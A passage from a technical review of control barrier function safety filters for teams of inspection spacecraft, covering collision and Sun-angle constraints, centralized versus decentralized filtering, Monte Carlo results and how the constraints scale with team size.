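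In *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions*, Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025) used both versions for small modules that move about on a tumbling satellite, with the stopping-distance form for motion in a plane and the high-order form in three dimensions. They warn that the high-order form may leave the filter without a solution if several modules are about to collide at once, especially with limited thrust. They did not see this happen with two modules, but so few modules are a weak test of the problem.

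### How fast two deputies may approach

The stopping-distance barrier starts from the hardest braking that a deputy can rely on, which is full thrust minus the worst natural acceleration. Dunlap and colleagues calculate it at maximum range and maximum velocity:

$$a_{max} = \frac{u_{max}}{m} - 3n^2 r_{max} - 2n v_{max} = 0.0833 - 0.0032 - 0.0021 \approx 0.078\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Now let both deputies brake at a_max, each pushing away from the other. The closing speed falls at 2a_max, so it reaches zero after c/(2a_max) seconds. The average closing speed over that time is c/2, and the gap therefore shrinks by

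$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{2a_{max}} = \frac{c^2}{4a_{max}}$$

This must be no more than the available gap, D − 2r_d. Solving for c gives the speed limit and, from it, the barrier function:

$$c \le \sqrt{4a_{max}(D-2r_d)}, \qquad h = \sqrt{4a_{max}(D-2r_d)} - c$$

The chief cannot brake, so only the deputy's own acceleration, at most a_max, can slow the approach. The deputy's stopping distance is therefore c²/(2a_max), with a 2 in place of the 4 in the formula for two deputies.

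When the centres of two deputies are 20 m apart, the gap between them is 10 m, and they may close at up to √(4 × 0.078 × 10), or about 1.77 m/s. For one deputy approaching a chief of the same radius, the limit is 1.25 m/s. The higher limit is safe only if both deputies brake. Doubling the braking halves the stopping distance at a given speed but raises the permitted speed by only 41%, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

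The factor of 4 also assumes that the two deputies have the same maximum acceleration. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) had already derived the general form for ground robots, in which 2(a_i + a_j) replaces 4a_max. A team pairing a 12 kg deputy with a heavier one carrying the same thrusters would need this version. If the filter used the factor of 4 with the lighter craft's acceleration, it would allow speeds from which the pair could not stop in time.

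### The inequality the filter solves

The filter requires that h fall no faster than α(h), where α is the strengthening function introduced earlier. Differentiating h takes three steps. The square root changes as the gap changes. The closing speed changes as the two deputies accelerate. And the line between them turns, which alters how much of their relative velocity counts as closing speed. Collecting the thrust on the left gives

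$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbf e\cdot(\mathbf u_i-\mathbf u_j)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{a_{max}}{D-2r_d}}\;-\;\alpha(h)\;-\;\frac{\|\Delta\mathbf v\|^2-c^2}{D}\;-\;\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf N$$

- The left side is the acceleration with which the two thrust commands, **u**_i and **u**_j, push the deputies apart.
- The first term on the right is the braking needed to keep pace with the speed limit, which drops as the gap shrinks.
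- α(h) is the allowance for being below the limit.
- The third term comes from sideways motion. Two deputies that are passing each other, rather than meeting head-on, need less braking because the line between them is turning. The term is never negative before its minus sign, so a head-on approach is the worst case and the stopping-distance argument covers the others.
- **N** is the natural acceleration of one deputy relative to the other.

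The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, so **N** has the same form as the natural acceleration of a deputy relative to the chief, with differences in place of positions and velocities:

$$\mathbf N = (3n^2\Delta x + 2n\Delta\dot y,\ \ -2n\Delta\dot x,\ \ -n^2\Delta z)$$

Wang and colleagues have the other terms but no **N**, since their robots drive on a floor.

The inequality is linear in the two commands, so it can be added directly to the quadratic program. For two deputies alone, the program always has a solution inside the safe set. In that set, c cannot exceed the speed limit, so the first term cannot exceed 2a_max, which is exactly what the pair can deliver. The thrust reserved when calculating a_max covers **N**, because the difference between two natural accelerations is at most twice the largest possible for one deputy.

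Take two deputies 20 m apart along the chief's direction of travel, closing head-on at 1.2 m/s, and let α(h) = 0.1h. The first term is 0.106 m/s². The margin h is 0.57 m/s, so the allowance is 0.057 m/s². The sideways and natural terms are zero here. The deputies must push apart with at least 0.049 m/s², which for a mass of 12 kg means

$$\mathbf e\cdot(\mathbf u_i-\mathbf u_j)\ \ge\ 0.59\ \text{N}$$

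Suppose both policies request 1 N towards the other deputy, a difference of −2 N. If one optimization chooses both commands, the smallest total correction shifts each by the same amount, and each deputy brakes with 0.30 N. The inequality constrains only the difference between the commands, so it would also be satisfied if one deputy braked with 0.59 N and the other coasted. Accelerating both deputies equally in the same direction would not affect it. At the full 1.77 m/s, no allowance remains and each deputy has to brake with 0.94 N, nearly all its available thrust.

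Parikh and colleagues compared this barrier with a method that predicts a collision along the planned path and then searches for a correction. In a simulation of two modules whose paths crossed, the barrier used 2.03 newton-seconds of thrust in total and the predictive method used 3.27. The predictive method also left the modules stuck facing each other for a while, because their evasive moves mirrored each other. This was a single, deliberately symmetrical case, but the result fits the filter's design, which keeps each correction as small as possible.

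### The Sun and the line between two deputies

A team may want one deputy to photograph another, for instance to check it for damage. Dunlap and colleagues therefore added a rule that a deputy must never be where turning its camera towards a neighbour would make it face the Sun. The rule applies even when no deputy is photographing another.

With a 60-degree field of view, the direction from each deputy to the other must stay at least 30 degrees from the direction of the Sun, since either could be the one looking. The forbidden positions for a deputy's neighbour therefore form two cones that meet at that deputy, one opening towards the Sun and the other away from it. Together the cones cover about 13% of all directions.

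The filter finds the point on the nearer cone that is closest to the neighbour, and treats the surface there as a wall. The barrier is again a stopping distance:

$$h = \sqrt{2a_{max}\,s} - c_s$$

Here s is the distance to that point and c_s is the speed of approach, measured relative to a surface that turns with the Sun. (The formula printed in the 2023 paper turns the cone the opposite way from the paper's own model of the Sun, presumably because of a misprint.) The factor is 2 even though both deputies can move the line, so this barrier is more cautious than the one for separation. When the line passes 90 degrees from the Sun, the filter swaps the deputies' roles so that one formula can handle both cones.

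Because the rule depends on an angle, two deputies violate it whenever the Sun lies along the line between them, whether they are 20 m or 1,000 m apart. Greater distance makes a collision less urgent, but here it only changes how the violation comes about. At 20 m, a sideways relative speed of 0.5 m/s turns the line by 1.4 degrees per second, so either deputy can swing it into the Sun within a minute. At 1,000 m, the same speed turns the line by only 0.03 degrees per second, half the rate at which the Sun moves around the frame.

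Two deputies that hold fixed positions in the orbital plane also break the rule for a third of every orbit. The Sun sweeps along the line between them twice per orbit, and each time they are in violation for about 17 minutes. They can avoid this by keeping that line more than 30 degrees out of the orbital plane, but their natural motion keeps pulling them back towards the plane.

Letting the deputies drift around each other uses less fuel. On a free relative ellipse in the orbital plane, the line between them turns once per orbit in the same direction as the Sun, at most 19.5 degrees ahead of or behind a steady rotation. If the line starts out roughly at right angles to the Sun, it stays clear of both cones indefinitely without using fuel, as long as the Clohessy-Wiltshire model holds. A filter that corrects one step at a time cannot plan this arrangement, so it would have to come from the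 policy or an operator.

### Drifting past a neighbour

The third pairwise constraint asks what happens if both deputies stop thrusting now. With **p**(t) for the position after t seconds of drift, Dunlap and colleagues require

$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\ \|\mathbf p_i(t)-\mathbf p_j(t)\| - 2r_d \ \ge\ 0, \qquad T = 500\ \text{s}$$

The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations have an exact solution for drift, so the filter can calculate these paths without simulating them step by step.

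This rule covers the failure of one deputy as well as the simultaneous failure of both. If one deputy loses its thrusters, the other can stop thrusting too, and the two will not collide for at least the next 500 seconds. The separation barrier offers no comparable protection because it assumes both deputies can brake.

In *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems*, Guffanti and D'Amico (2022) divide protection against collisions after a fault into three kinds. A reactive system computes a new path after the fault, a proactive one always keeps a powered escape manoeuvre available, and a passive one flies only paths that stay clear without any control. They expect a real mission to need all three, and argue that the first two are not enough for small craft built from commercial parts, which increasingly suffer faults that leave them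 temporarily unable to replan or thrust. Of the three kinds, the separation barrier is closest to proactive protection because it preserves the ability to brake.

Passive safety restricts head-on approaches far more than the separation barrier does. When two deputies are 20 m apart along the direction of travel, the barrier allows a direct approach at 1.77 m/s, while passive safety allows only about 0.03 m/s. Above 0.03 m/s, they would drift to within 10 m of each other during the 500 seconds.

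The separation barrier still matters for oblique passes. Two deputies 20 m apart would miss each other if they drifted, even at a few metres per second, as long as their relative velocity points more than about 30 degrees away from the line between them. The drift rule therefore does not limit their speed, but the separation barrier caps the component directed at the other deputy.

Because the filter checks for collisions only over the next 500 seconds, coasting can stop being an acceptable command. If the filter checked all future time, coasting would always be acceptable, because a path that never leads to a collision remains safe as the deputies follow it. With the finite limit, two deputies on course to collide in 501 seconds satisfy the rule now but will be at its edge a second later. The filter then has to push them apart, which takes little thrust with over eight minutes to spare.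 But if the deputies lose their thrusters before then, they may still collide after the 500 seconds are over.

A fixed horizon works less well near the Moon. Takubo, Manuel and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Optimal N-Spacecraft Swarm Reconfiguration in Non-Keplerian Cislunar Orbits*, point out that motion there is so sensitive to small errors that the check would need a very long horizon, and a simplified model could predict the drift badly. They replace the check with geometric conditions on the relative orbits. The simple prediction is much more reliable in low Earth orbit over a twelfth of a revolution.

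### What changed in December 2024

When Dunlap and colleagues moved to teams with learned controllers, they kept the separation barrier and dropped the other two pairwise constraints without giving a reason. The two omissions have very different consequences.

Without the pairwise Sun rule, the team loses only the assurance that any deputy could turn its camera towards any other at any moment, which the 2024 task does not require. The newer study models how each deputy turns, so the individual Sun rule now applies to the direction the camera points. That rule protects the camera whatever the target is, to the extent that the filter enforces it.

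Losing pairwise passive safety is more serious, because no other constraint replaces it. The individual limits became looser at the same time, with the permitted speed at 100 m from the chief rising from 0.41 to 0.97 m/s. Two deputies there, with their centres 20 m apart, may now approach each other head-on at 1.5 m/s and still satisfy every constraint. If both lost thrust, they would close the remaining 10 m in less than seven seconds. The 2023 filter would have prevented that state.

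The higher speeds also reduce the margin in the other barriers. A deputy moving at 5 m/s experiences a larger natural acceleration, so the 2023 formula for a_max now gives 0.071 m/s² instead of 0.078. In the speed-limit test, the worst case needs 0.080 m/s² of the 0.083 available, ten times as much as before. The test still passes, but it would fail if a thruster delivered 5% less than its rated force.

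The check at the end of each episode tests only for a collision with the chief, so it does not make up for the missing pairwise rule. A team can complete its inspection and count as a success while two of its deputies are drifting towards each other.

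## One filter for the team or one filter for each deputy

The inequality that keeps two deputies apart sets the total braking they must do but not how they divide it. A centralized filter sets the division by taking the state and requested command of every deputy and solving one optimization for all the commands together. A decentralized filter runs on a single deputy and chooses only that deputy's command. As Dunlap and colleagues define it in the 2023 study, it has the states of all the other deputies but not their commands.

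Both kinds of filter check the same constraints against the same positions and velocities. Writing R for the right-hand side of the separation inequality, deputies i and j must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbf e\cdot(\mathbf u_i-\mathbf u_j)\ \ge\ R$$

The filter on deputy i can calculate R and choose **u**_i, but it has no value for **u**_j, so the result depends heavily on what the engineer substitutes for **u**_j.

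### Why give each deputy its own filter

A centralized filter has to run on one computer, either on a deputy or on the ground. If that computer or its radio link fails, the whole team loses its filter. If each deputy runs its own filter, one failure leaves the other filters running. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) says that central coordination also scales poorly and reacts slowly as a team of robots grows.

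They also timed both versions on a laptop, with each robot considering only the robots near it. With 20 robots, the centralized optimization took 12 milliseconds per step and a single robot's own problem took 6. With 100 robots, the times were 238 and 8 milliseconds. An inspection team has perhaps five deputies, and the filter in the December 2024 study has one second for each step, so computing time is a weak reason to decentralize.

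Independence is a better reason to give each deputy its own filter, though the independence is only partial. Each filter needs the position and velocity of every other deputy, which its spacecraft must measure or receive by radio. If the deputies broadcast their states, they still depend on a network, and the same message could also carry the three numbers of a thrust command. Sharing commands is difficult because each deputy's safe command depends on the others', and all of them have to choose at the same moment.

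### If only one deputy brakes

The separation barrier allows two deputies with 10 m of clear gap to close at up to 1.77 m/s. That limit assumes that both will brake at 0.078 m/s², the acceleration each can rely on. Starting at the limit, the possible outcomes are:

| Who brakes | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both deputies | they stop after about 11 seconds, just as the gap runs out |
| One deputy | they collide after 6.6 seconds at 1.25 m/s |
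| Neither | they collide after 5.7 seconds at 1.77 m/s |

The middle row follows from the formula for constant braking. The square of the closing speed falls by 2 × 0.078 × 10, from 3.12 to 1.56, so the speed at impact is √1.56, or 1.25. A single deputy at full braking therefore removes less than a third of the closing speed before impact.

A neighbouring deputy may fail to brake because its thrusters have failed or because it is using its thrust to satisfy another constraint. Both deputies can also fail to brake if each filter's calculation assumes that the other deputy will.

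An engineer could avoid that by setting the neighbour's unknown command to zero, so that each filter is designed to provide all the braking. With α(h) = 0.1h, the deputy's filter then has no solution once the pair closes faster than 1.38 m/s, because the required braking exceeds 1 N, even though the barrier classifies speeds up to 1.77 m/s as safe. A decentralized filter therefore needs a barrier that is compatible with its assumption about the neighbour.

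### Dividing the braking in advance

The simplest consistent choice gives each deputy a fixed share. For two identical deputies, the separation inequality splits into

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf u_i \ge \frac{R}{2}, \qquad -\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf u_j \ge \frac{R}{2}$$

Each deputy's filter can check its own half of the inequality without knowing the other deputy's command. The two halves add up to the original inequality, so the pair is safe if both deputies satisfy their halves. When a pair is isolated and inside the safe set, each deputy can always satisfy its half.

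In 2016, Wang and colleagues divided the duty to avoid collisions among unequal robots in proportion to their acceleration limits. In their laboratory test, three small robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and a larger one limited to 0.5 m/s² had to swap places. A small robot had 80% of the duty when it met the large one. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four reached their destinations.

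The 2016 paper also proves that robots can use different strengthening functions and remain safe, because each pair then behaves as if it used a weighted average of its two functions. In simulation, the robot with the more permissive function drove almost straight to its goal and the other went around it. An operator could spare a deputy that is low on fuel by giving it the more permissive function.

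Fixed shares can produce unnecessary corrections. If one policy in the earlier pair already requests the full 0.59 N of braking that the pair needs, and the other requests none, a centralized filter would leave both commands unchanged. With equal shares, the second deputy must also brake with about 0.30 N. The 2017 paper reports that decentralized filters intervene earlier for this reason. When 20 simulated robots swapped places across a circle, they also took longer with decentralized filters than with a centralized one. The paper's final snapshots are from time step 1,000 for the centralized run and 5,000 for the decentralized run, but the robots in the decentralized run had different controller gains, which may account for some of the gap.

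Unequal shares can be necessary as well as more efficient. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that an equal share can be physically impossible for a less capable robot, which causes a violation or a standstill. Two deputies of the same design can also become unequal in flight if one loses a thruster.

### Counting on less from the neighbour

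A more cautious filter counts on no help. Wang and colleagues use this form in 2017 for obstacles, which they treat as robots that hold a constant velocity. Applied to a neighbouring deputy, the formula has the same factor of 2 as the barrier against the chief:

$$c \le \sqrt{2a_{max}(D-2r_d)}$$

At a gap of 10 m, the speed limit falls from 1.77 to 1.25 m/s. The lower limit lets one deputy stop the approach alone if the other loses its thrusters and drifts, ignoring the small difference in their natural accelerations. This seems worthwhile for an inspection team, since the deputies have little need to approach each other quickly.

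The 2016 paper lets a robot assume partial help from its neighbour. The robot starts with the lowest plausible estimate of the neighbour's acceleration limit and raises it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair stays safe as long as neither robot overestimates the other's limit. However, the update rule never lowers an estimate, so if a deputy braked at full thrust and later lost its thrusters, its neighbours would still rely on that thrust. The method suits teams whose members don't know one another's design, but a spacecraft team would need to add fault detection.

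Guarding against a neighbour that accelerates towards the deputy is much harder. If both have the same thrusters, the deputy's full thrust away from the neighbour only cancels the neighbour's full thrust towards it. Without a speed limit, the closing speed never falls, so a filter that had to allow for this could not permit any approach.

Extra caution can also leave a vehicle with no permitted command. *Quadratic Programming for Continuous Control of Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems Under Uncertainty* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a robot midway between two obstacles, 0.71 units from each. With a safety distance of 0.6, the filter has a solution. If the designer raises the distance to 1.0 to allow for errors in following commands, the robot has to move away from both obstacles at once, which is impossible.

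### Exchanging commands

If the deputies broadcast their commands, each filter receives the missing term one step late. Using the last broadcast as if it were current can make the pair oscillate. Suppose both policies request no thrust and the pair needs 0.59 N of braking in total. In the first second, each filter treats the other's command as zero and brakes with 0.59 N, so together they apply twice the thrust needed. In the next second, each filter uses the other's last broadcast of 0.59 N, so both coast. Giving each deputy a minimum share of the braking, and using the broadcasts only to adjust the rest, would prevent this.

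Another option is for every deputy to solve the whole team's problem and apply only its own part of the answer. If they all start from the same states and requests, they reach the same answer without a central computer. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, a preprint from December 2020, reports simulations in which a decentralized method where each vehicle considered every vehicle's command did as well as a centralized filter. Methods in which each vehicle considered only its own command more often left vehicles stuck short of their goals. In the December 2024 study, all deputies on an inspection team run copies of the same network, so a deputy that received a neighbour's observations could calculate the neighbour's requested command itself.

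The decentralized filter in *Guaranteed obstacle avoidance for multi-robot operations with limited actuation*, by Chen, Singletary and Ames, uses a backup manoeuvre to guarantee safety without any messages between robots. Simple broadcasts only improve its performance. A filter like this suits spacecraft better than one whose safety depends on the next message arriving.

### What the 2023 study did

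The stopping-distance constraints in the 2023 study come from *Guaranteeing Safety via Active-Set Invariance Filters* (Hibbard, Topcu and Hobbs, 2022), which applied the same type of filter to spacecraft teams. Dunlap and colleagues credit that paper for the rules on avoiding the chief, staying out of the Sun cone and staying within range. They enforced the same constraints with both kinds of filter and compared the results.

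They do not state what value the decentralized filter uses for a neighbour's command. Their separation barrier includes the factor of 4 "because both deputies can slow down to avoid a collision", which is consistent with a filter with equal shares. If the filter instead set the neighbour's command to zero, it would have the gap between 1.38 and 1.77 m/s described above. Anyone reproducing the decentralized filter would first have to determine which value to use.

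The first test used five deputies and lasted 3,000 seconds. The conventional controller tried to drive all of them to the chief's position for 1,000 seconds, then beyond the maximum range for 2,000. Both filters kept every constraint, though the deputies moved slightly differently under each. The test was demanding, but it covered only one scenario.

To cover more cases, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo study, which repeats a simulation from many sampled starting states. They ran both filters from the same 2,000 starting states, with five deputies and 500 seconds per run. They redrew any starting state that already violated a constraint. The requested command was always zero, so the deputies drifted unless a filter intervened. A run counted as a failure if any deputy violated a constraint or if the optimization found no command that satisfied every constraint.

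| Filter | Constraints | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | all | 100% |
| Decentralized | all | 90.95% |
| Decentralized | all except the pairwise Sun rule | 100% |

The decentralized filter failed in 181 of the 2,000 runs. Every failure came from the pairwise Sun rule, which keeps the line between two deputies away from the Sun. Repeating the runs from the same starts without that rule produced no failures.

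### How duties come into conflict

A deputy must satisfy the constraints it shares with all its neighbours using a single thrust command, and those constraints can conflict. Suppose three deputies are in a line, with B at rest in the middle. A and C are on either side, each 20 m from B, centre to centre, and approaching it at 1 m/s. This example ignores orbital effects and every constraint except separation, and assumes that no policy requests thrust.

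Each pair needs 0.14 N of braking at first. A centralized filter has A and C each brake with 0.14 N and leaves B alone. As the gaps shrink, it raises their braking to nearly 0.9 N, still within the thrusters' limit, and both stop short of B.

With equal shares, B has to push away from A with 0.07 N and away from C with 0.07 N. These forces point in opposite directions, so B's filter has no solution. The filters on A and C command only half of the required braking, since B is meant to supply the other half. If B coasts, the shortfall grows, and A and C brake at full thrust too late to avoid hitting B at a little under half a metre per second. All three filters have exact positions and velocities throughout. A and C could stop in time, but their formulas do not account for B being unable to supply its share.

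Dunlap and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for their failures. The barrier for the Sun rule assumes a deputy can use its full acceleration to stay out of the cone. A deputy that has to satisfy conflicting constraints at once may not have that acceleration available, and its neighbours' filters do not account for this. The centralized filter includes all the constraints in one problem, so it can have another deputy move instead.

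The barrier's factor of 2 for the Sun rule supports this explanation, because it means one deputy at full thrust can keep the line out of the cone while the other coasts. An inactive neighbour alone would not normally cause a failure, so the deputies that could have corrected the line must have had other constraints to satisfy as well.

It also makes sense that the Sun rule failed and the separation rule did not. Separation matters only when two deputies are close together, whereas the Sun rule applies at any distance, so a deputy may have to correct for several distant neighbours at once. The Sun also moves by 29 degrees during a 500-second run, so the forbidden cones sweep across some of the lines between deputies and force the filters to act even if no policy requests any movement.

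Dunlap and colleagues suggest changing the strengthening function, relaxing the Sun rule when necessary, or removing the rule, but they report testing only removal. Relaxing the rule would give up less than removing it, and the slack variables they introduced in 2024 would allow this. The pairwise Sun rule is a good candidate for relaxing because breaking it does harm only when one deputy is pointing its camera at the other.

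### How much the 2,000 runs prove

The comparison between the filters is strong evidence that the missing commands matter. The centralized filter succeeded in all 181 cases where the decentralized one failed, and because both were run from the same 2,000 starting states, random variation in those states cannot explain the difference.

The 100% results show only that the true failure rate is below about 0.15%, or one run in 670, with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n, where n is 2,000 here. The figure is approximate because the researchers used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the starts more evenly than independent draws would. It also applies only to starts sampled in the same way, teams of five deputies, and runs of 500 seconds, a fraction of the time an inspection takes.

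Even without a filter, none of the 2,000 starts would have led to a collision during its run. Every start had to satisfy the passive safety rules, meaning that no deputy would hit the chief or another deputy during 500 seconds of drift, and the runs lasted exactly 500 seconds with no requested thrust. The study is therefore a poor test of whether a filter can stop a collision. It is a reasonable test of whether a filter can satisfy many constraints at once, because the filters still had to keep the deputies within the speed limits and out of the Sun cones, and preserve passive safety as the 500-second window moved forward.

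The repeat without the Sun rule also doesn't show whether the decentralized filter divides the braking correctly, because passive safety limits a head-on approach across a 10 m gap to about 0.03 m/s, far below the speeds at which it matters whether one or both deputies brake. Under the December 2024 constraints, which include neither passive safety between deputies nor the pairwise Sun rule, a decentralized filter would avoid the failures of 2023 but would depend on the separation barrier in the situations that the Monte Carlo study left out.

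A learned policy would test the filters harder than the 2,000 runs did. It might steer two deputies towards the same patch of uninspected surface and keep requesting thrust in that direction for as long as the filter overrode it. A more informative study would take its starting states from flights by trained teams, run both filters for a complete inspection, and count how often a deputy's optimization has no solution.

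### Filters that negotiate

Several filters from 2025 and 2026 deal directly with the missing command. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) assumes, like the 2023 decentralized filter, that every agent knows all the states but must choose its action alone. The filter first looks for an action that is safe whatever the other agents do. If even one agent finds such an action, the team satisfies the safety condition for that step.

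Often no such action exists, for example when two deputies with equal thrusters are already closing on each other. The agent then falls back on a joint policy that engineers already know is safe. That policy leaves some safety margin, which the method divides equally among the agents, and each agent may depart from the safe policy only as far as its share allows. The permitted deviations therefore shrink as the team grows. Because the method allows for random disturbances and an uncertain model of the motion, it guarantees safety only with some probability and over a set number of steps.

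*Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) presents a filter that divides responsibility for safety among the agents and adjusts the division as they communicate. Each agent solves its own small problem and sends its neighbours a few numbers, including a measure of how much each safety condition restricts it. The agents then shift part of the responsibility to those that can meet it more easily. Their commands satisfy the joint constraints throughout the exchange and approach the commands a centralized filter would choose.

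This result holds only if every agent's own problem has a solution throughout. If the negotiation started from equal shares, deputy B's problem in the example would have no solution, so the guarantee would not cover the case where B most needs help. Butler and colleagues address this with a rule from evolutionary biology. An agent may give up some of its safety margin if the benefit to a neighbour, weighted by the neighbour's importance, is greater than the agent's own loss. For spacecraft, an operator would have to decide in advance which deputy matters more.

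*Distributed Safety-Critical Control for Formation Reconfiguration of Satellite Cluster*, by Chen, Wu and Sun, comes closer to the inspection problem. Its distributed filter prevents collisions while a large cluster of satellites changes formation, and it addresses cases where the safety constraints and thrust limits cannot all be satisfied at once. None of these methods has yet been tested on inspection, with its Sun cones and learned policies. Research on filters for inspection teams is continuing, though. *SAFTER* (2026), a paper on filters for learned controllers, cites Lin and Wu's *Safety-critical control for multiple spacecraft close-proximity inspection*, also from 2026.

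A team can also share one filter while each member runs its own policy. In *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (Yago Nieto, Anahory Simoes and Colombo, 2026), each drone plans its own movement from local information, then a single optimization corrects the thrust of all the drones. Inspecting deputies could do the same while their radio links work, and fall back on individual filters when the links fail.

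When a ground robot's filter finds no solution, the robot can stop. Wang and colleagues (2017) use braking to a standstill as the fallback and widen the safety margins so that there is always room to stop. In a two-robot simulation, the wider margins raised total intervention time from 4.5 to 5.4 seconds. A deputy has no equivalent fallback, because holding still 100 m above the chief would use about 1.9 m/s of delta-v per orbit, and the Sun would keep moving.

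The individual filters could instead use the lower speed limit, which assumes that the neighbour coasts and is 1.25 m/s with a 10 m gap. If two deputies lost contact while closing faster than that but no faster than 1.77 m/s, both would brake as hard as they could and stop in time. But if one had gone silent because it had lost all power, it would not brake, and they would collide. To cover that case, the centralized filter would have to keep the deputies below the lower limit even while every link was working.

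## How shared constraints grow with the number of deputies

Every deputy that joins a team shares constraints with all the deputies already there. A team of two has one pair, a team of five has ten, and a team of twenty has 190. The filter's optimization gets bigger and each filter needs more information, but neither is much of a problem for twenty deputies. Crowding around the chief and constraints that require opposite commands are harder to solve, because a faster computer does not help with either.

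### Counting the rows

Each constraint adds one inequality, or row, to the quadratic program. The 2023 list from Dunlap and colleagues has eight rows per deputy and three per pair, leaving out the thrust limits and the fuel limit. A centralized filter counts each pair once, while a decentralized filter covers one deputy and its N − 1 neighbours:

$$\text{centralized: } 8N + \frac{3N(N-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{decentralized: } 8 + 3(N-1)$$

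The December 2024 list has 13 rows per deputy and one per pair. Neither study gives totals, but they follow from the lists.

| Deputies | Centralized, 2023 list | Decentralized, 2023 list | Centralized, 2024 list | Decentralized, 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 11 | 27 | 14 |
| 5 | 70 | 20 | 75 | 17 |
| 10 | 215 | 35 | 175 | 22 |
| 20 | 730 | 65 | 450 | 32 |

With the 2023 constraint list, a centralized filter has more pairwise constraint rows than individual ones when there are seven or more deputies, and a decentralized filter does when there are four or more. With the 2024 list, a centralized filter has more pairwise rows only when there are at least 28 deputies.

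Parikh and colleagues warn that one constraint per pair may not scale to a large number of spacecraft. Recent work on other vehicles is reassuring about computing time. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) built centralized and decentralized filters for road vehicles with learned policies. The centralized filter's computing time grows with the number of vehicles, but the decentralized one stays fast enough for real-time use in dense traffic. In *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026), each simulated robot's filter had one constraint row per neighbour. Solving time grew in proportion to the size of the team but stayed under 7 milliseconds with 50 robots.

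*Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that distributed computing time stays roughly constant as a line of vehicles grows from 5 to 40. This time excludes communication and assumes that all the vehicles compute in parallel. A line of vehicles is also an easy case, because each vehicle mainly has to keep its distance from the one ahead.

An inspection team has more time for each calculation. The 2024 filter runs once a second, and a computer a hundred times slower than the one in the 50-robot test would solve a problem that took 7 milliseconds there in 0.7 seconds. Stephenson and Schaub report that their shield takes an average of 79 milliseconds with one deputy, but it runs only before a burn.

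### Which pairs the filter can ignore

Two deputies on opposite sides of the chief are in no danger of colliding in the next few seconds, so a filter can leave out their separation row. The cut-off distance follows from the speed limits. In the 2023 study, a deputy may fly at 1 m/s along each axis, or √3 m/s diagonally, so two deputies can close at no more than 2√3, about 3.46 m/s. Putting that speed into the separation barrier gives

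$$D = 2r_d + \frac{c^2}{4a_{max}} = 10 + \frac{12}{4\times 0.078} \approx 48\ \text{m}$$

When the centres of two spacecraft are more than 48 m apart, no permitted speed can put the pair at the separation limit. A filter that checks once a second should add about 3.5 m to that distance to allow for how much closer they can get between checks.

Leaving the row out until then would keep an isolated pair safe, but it could make the first correction more abrupt. With α(h) = 0.1h, the full filter may start correcting a fast approach at about 170 m.

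The speed limit near the chief allows a much shorter cut-off. Within 100 m of the chief, the 2023 limit is 0.41 m/s per deputy, and two deputies can be at the separation limit only if their centres are within about 12 m. The looser December 2024 limits raise that distance to 23 m, and far from the chief they raise the cut-off from 48 m to about 580 m. A filter under the 2024 rules therefore needs a cut-off that depends on where the deputies are or how fast they move.

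Xu and colleagues use each vehicle's current speed to work out how far it could travel before stopping, allowing for one more step of acceleration. If two vehicles are further apart than the sum of these distances, their sizes and a safety gap, the filter drops the constraint between them. Xu and colleagues prove that such a pair stays safe for that step without the constraint. Both vehicles get the same answer from the shared data, so neither can drop a constraint that the other is still relying on.

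The other two pairwise constraints from 2023 are harder to prune. Two deputies closing at 3.46 m/s could cover 1.7 km in the 500 seconds of drift that the passive-safety rule considers, and the permitted region is only 2 km across. The pairwise Sun rule depends on an angle, so it has no cut-off distance, but a filter could skip it when the angle is large enough. For a pair 1,000 m apart, the Sun barrier cannot be at its limit if the line between them is more than about 8 degrees outside the forbidden cones. For a pair 50 m apart, no angle is large enough to rule this out at the highest permitted speeds.

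In a widely spread team of 20, distance alone would remove up to 190 of the 570 pairwise rows on the 2023 list. It could remove all the pairwise rows on the 2024 list, where separation is the only pairwise rule.

### What each filter has to know

The learned policy in the 2024 study takes in a fixed-size summary regardless of team size. The filter needs more data as the team grows because, as Dunlap and colleagues note, the separation constraint requires the full position and velocity of every other deputy.

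Each neighbour's state is six numbers, so a deputy needs 24 numbers in a team of five and 114 in a team of twenty. If every deputy broadcasts its own state, the radio traffic is small. A centralized filter also has to collect the deputies' requested commands and send back the corrected ones.

Missing data is a bigger concern than the amount of data. Suppose each neighbour's update independently fails to arrive 1% of the time. A deputy in a team of five lacks at least one update in about 4% of steps, and a deputy in a team of twenty in about 17%. The policy could probably still work without those updates, since even the teams whose policies received nothing about one another finished the task, but the filter cannot compute a correct separation row for a neighbour whose position it does not have.

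Pruning reduces this need as well as the number of rows. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) assumes that two agents can exchange information only within a set distance, so each agent's neighbours change as the agents move. For an inspection team, a radio range somewhat longer than the cut-off would be enough to enforce separation, but not the pairwise Sun rule or 500 seconds of passive safety, which can involve deputies on opposite sides of the permitted region.

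Stephenson and Schaub's jointly trained policies receive the same positions and velocities that their shield needs, so their system does not have this mismatch between policy and filter.

### More deputies in the same space

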